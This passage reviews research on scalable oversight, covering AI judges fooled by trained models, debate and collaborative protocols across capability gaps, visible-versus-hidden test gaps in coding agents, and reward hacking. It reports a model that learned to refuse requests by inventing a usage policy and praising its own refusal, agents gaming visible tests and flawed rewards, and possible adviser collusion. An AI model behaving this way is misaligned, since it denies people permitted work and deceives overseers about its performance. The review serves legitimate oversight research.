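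The judge's accuracy seems to matter more than its lead over the model. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But with only 12 pairings of model and judge, Wang couldn't formally separate the effects of accuracy and lead. The model's average accuracy on new problems didn't rise by more than four percentage points in any pairing.

A small model can learn to fool a judge it never trained against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters against a judge with 4 billion, which they had taught to imitate the reasoning of a judge with 120 billion. The model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then praise its own refusal. This fooled both the large judge and GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's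 creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Through trial and error, the model had found a weakness that several judges shared, so an overseer can't assume a judge is safe just because it is more capable than the AI.

A wide capability gap can also help the judge if one of the more capable systems works on the judge's side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer and another criticise it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, and in all three the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. One of these pairings had the widest gap in the study, with the debater able to solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge 12.5%. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic and judge were about equally good at judging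 answers and the judges checked answers less often once a critic had spoken.

People gained from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the participants started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser did not help. Small AI judges, which were also far less capable than the debaters, showed no comparable gain in most settings. The size of the capability gap between judge and debater therefore doesn't explain why people gained more.

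The best oversight protocol may depend on the size of the capability gap between the overseer and the AI. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the collaborative format, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. An overseer who falls further behind might therefore do better by switching from debate to the collaborative format, but only if the advisers aren't colluding.

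More capable systems don't always exploit their judges more. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how much better coding agents did on tests they could see than on hidden ones. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and the gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. This is probably because a working program passes both sets of tests, so a model that can write one has little need for shortcuts.

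When bad work is rewarded more than good work, greater capability can make the results worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards in four simulated environments. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the intended task. In some cases, performance dropped sharply once capability crossed a threshold. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) notes that exploitation appeared in five of Pan et al.'s nine settings, and describes a typical pattern in which the flawed reward and real performance rise together at first, then performance collapses while the reward keeps rising. An overseer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.
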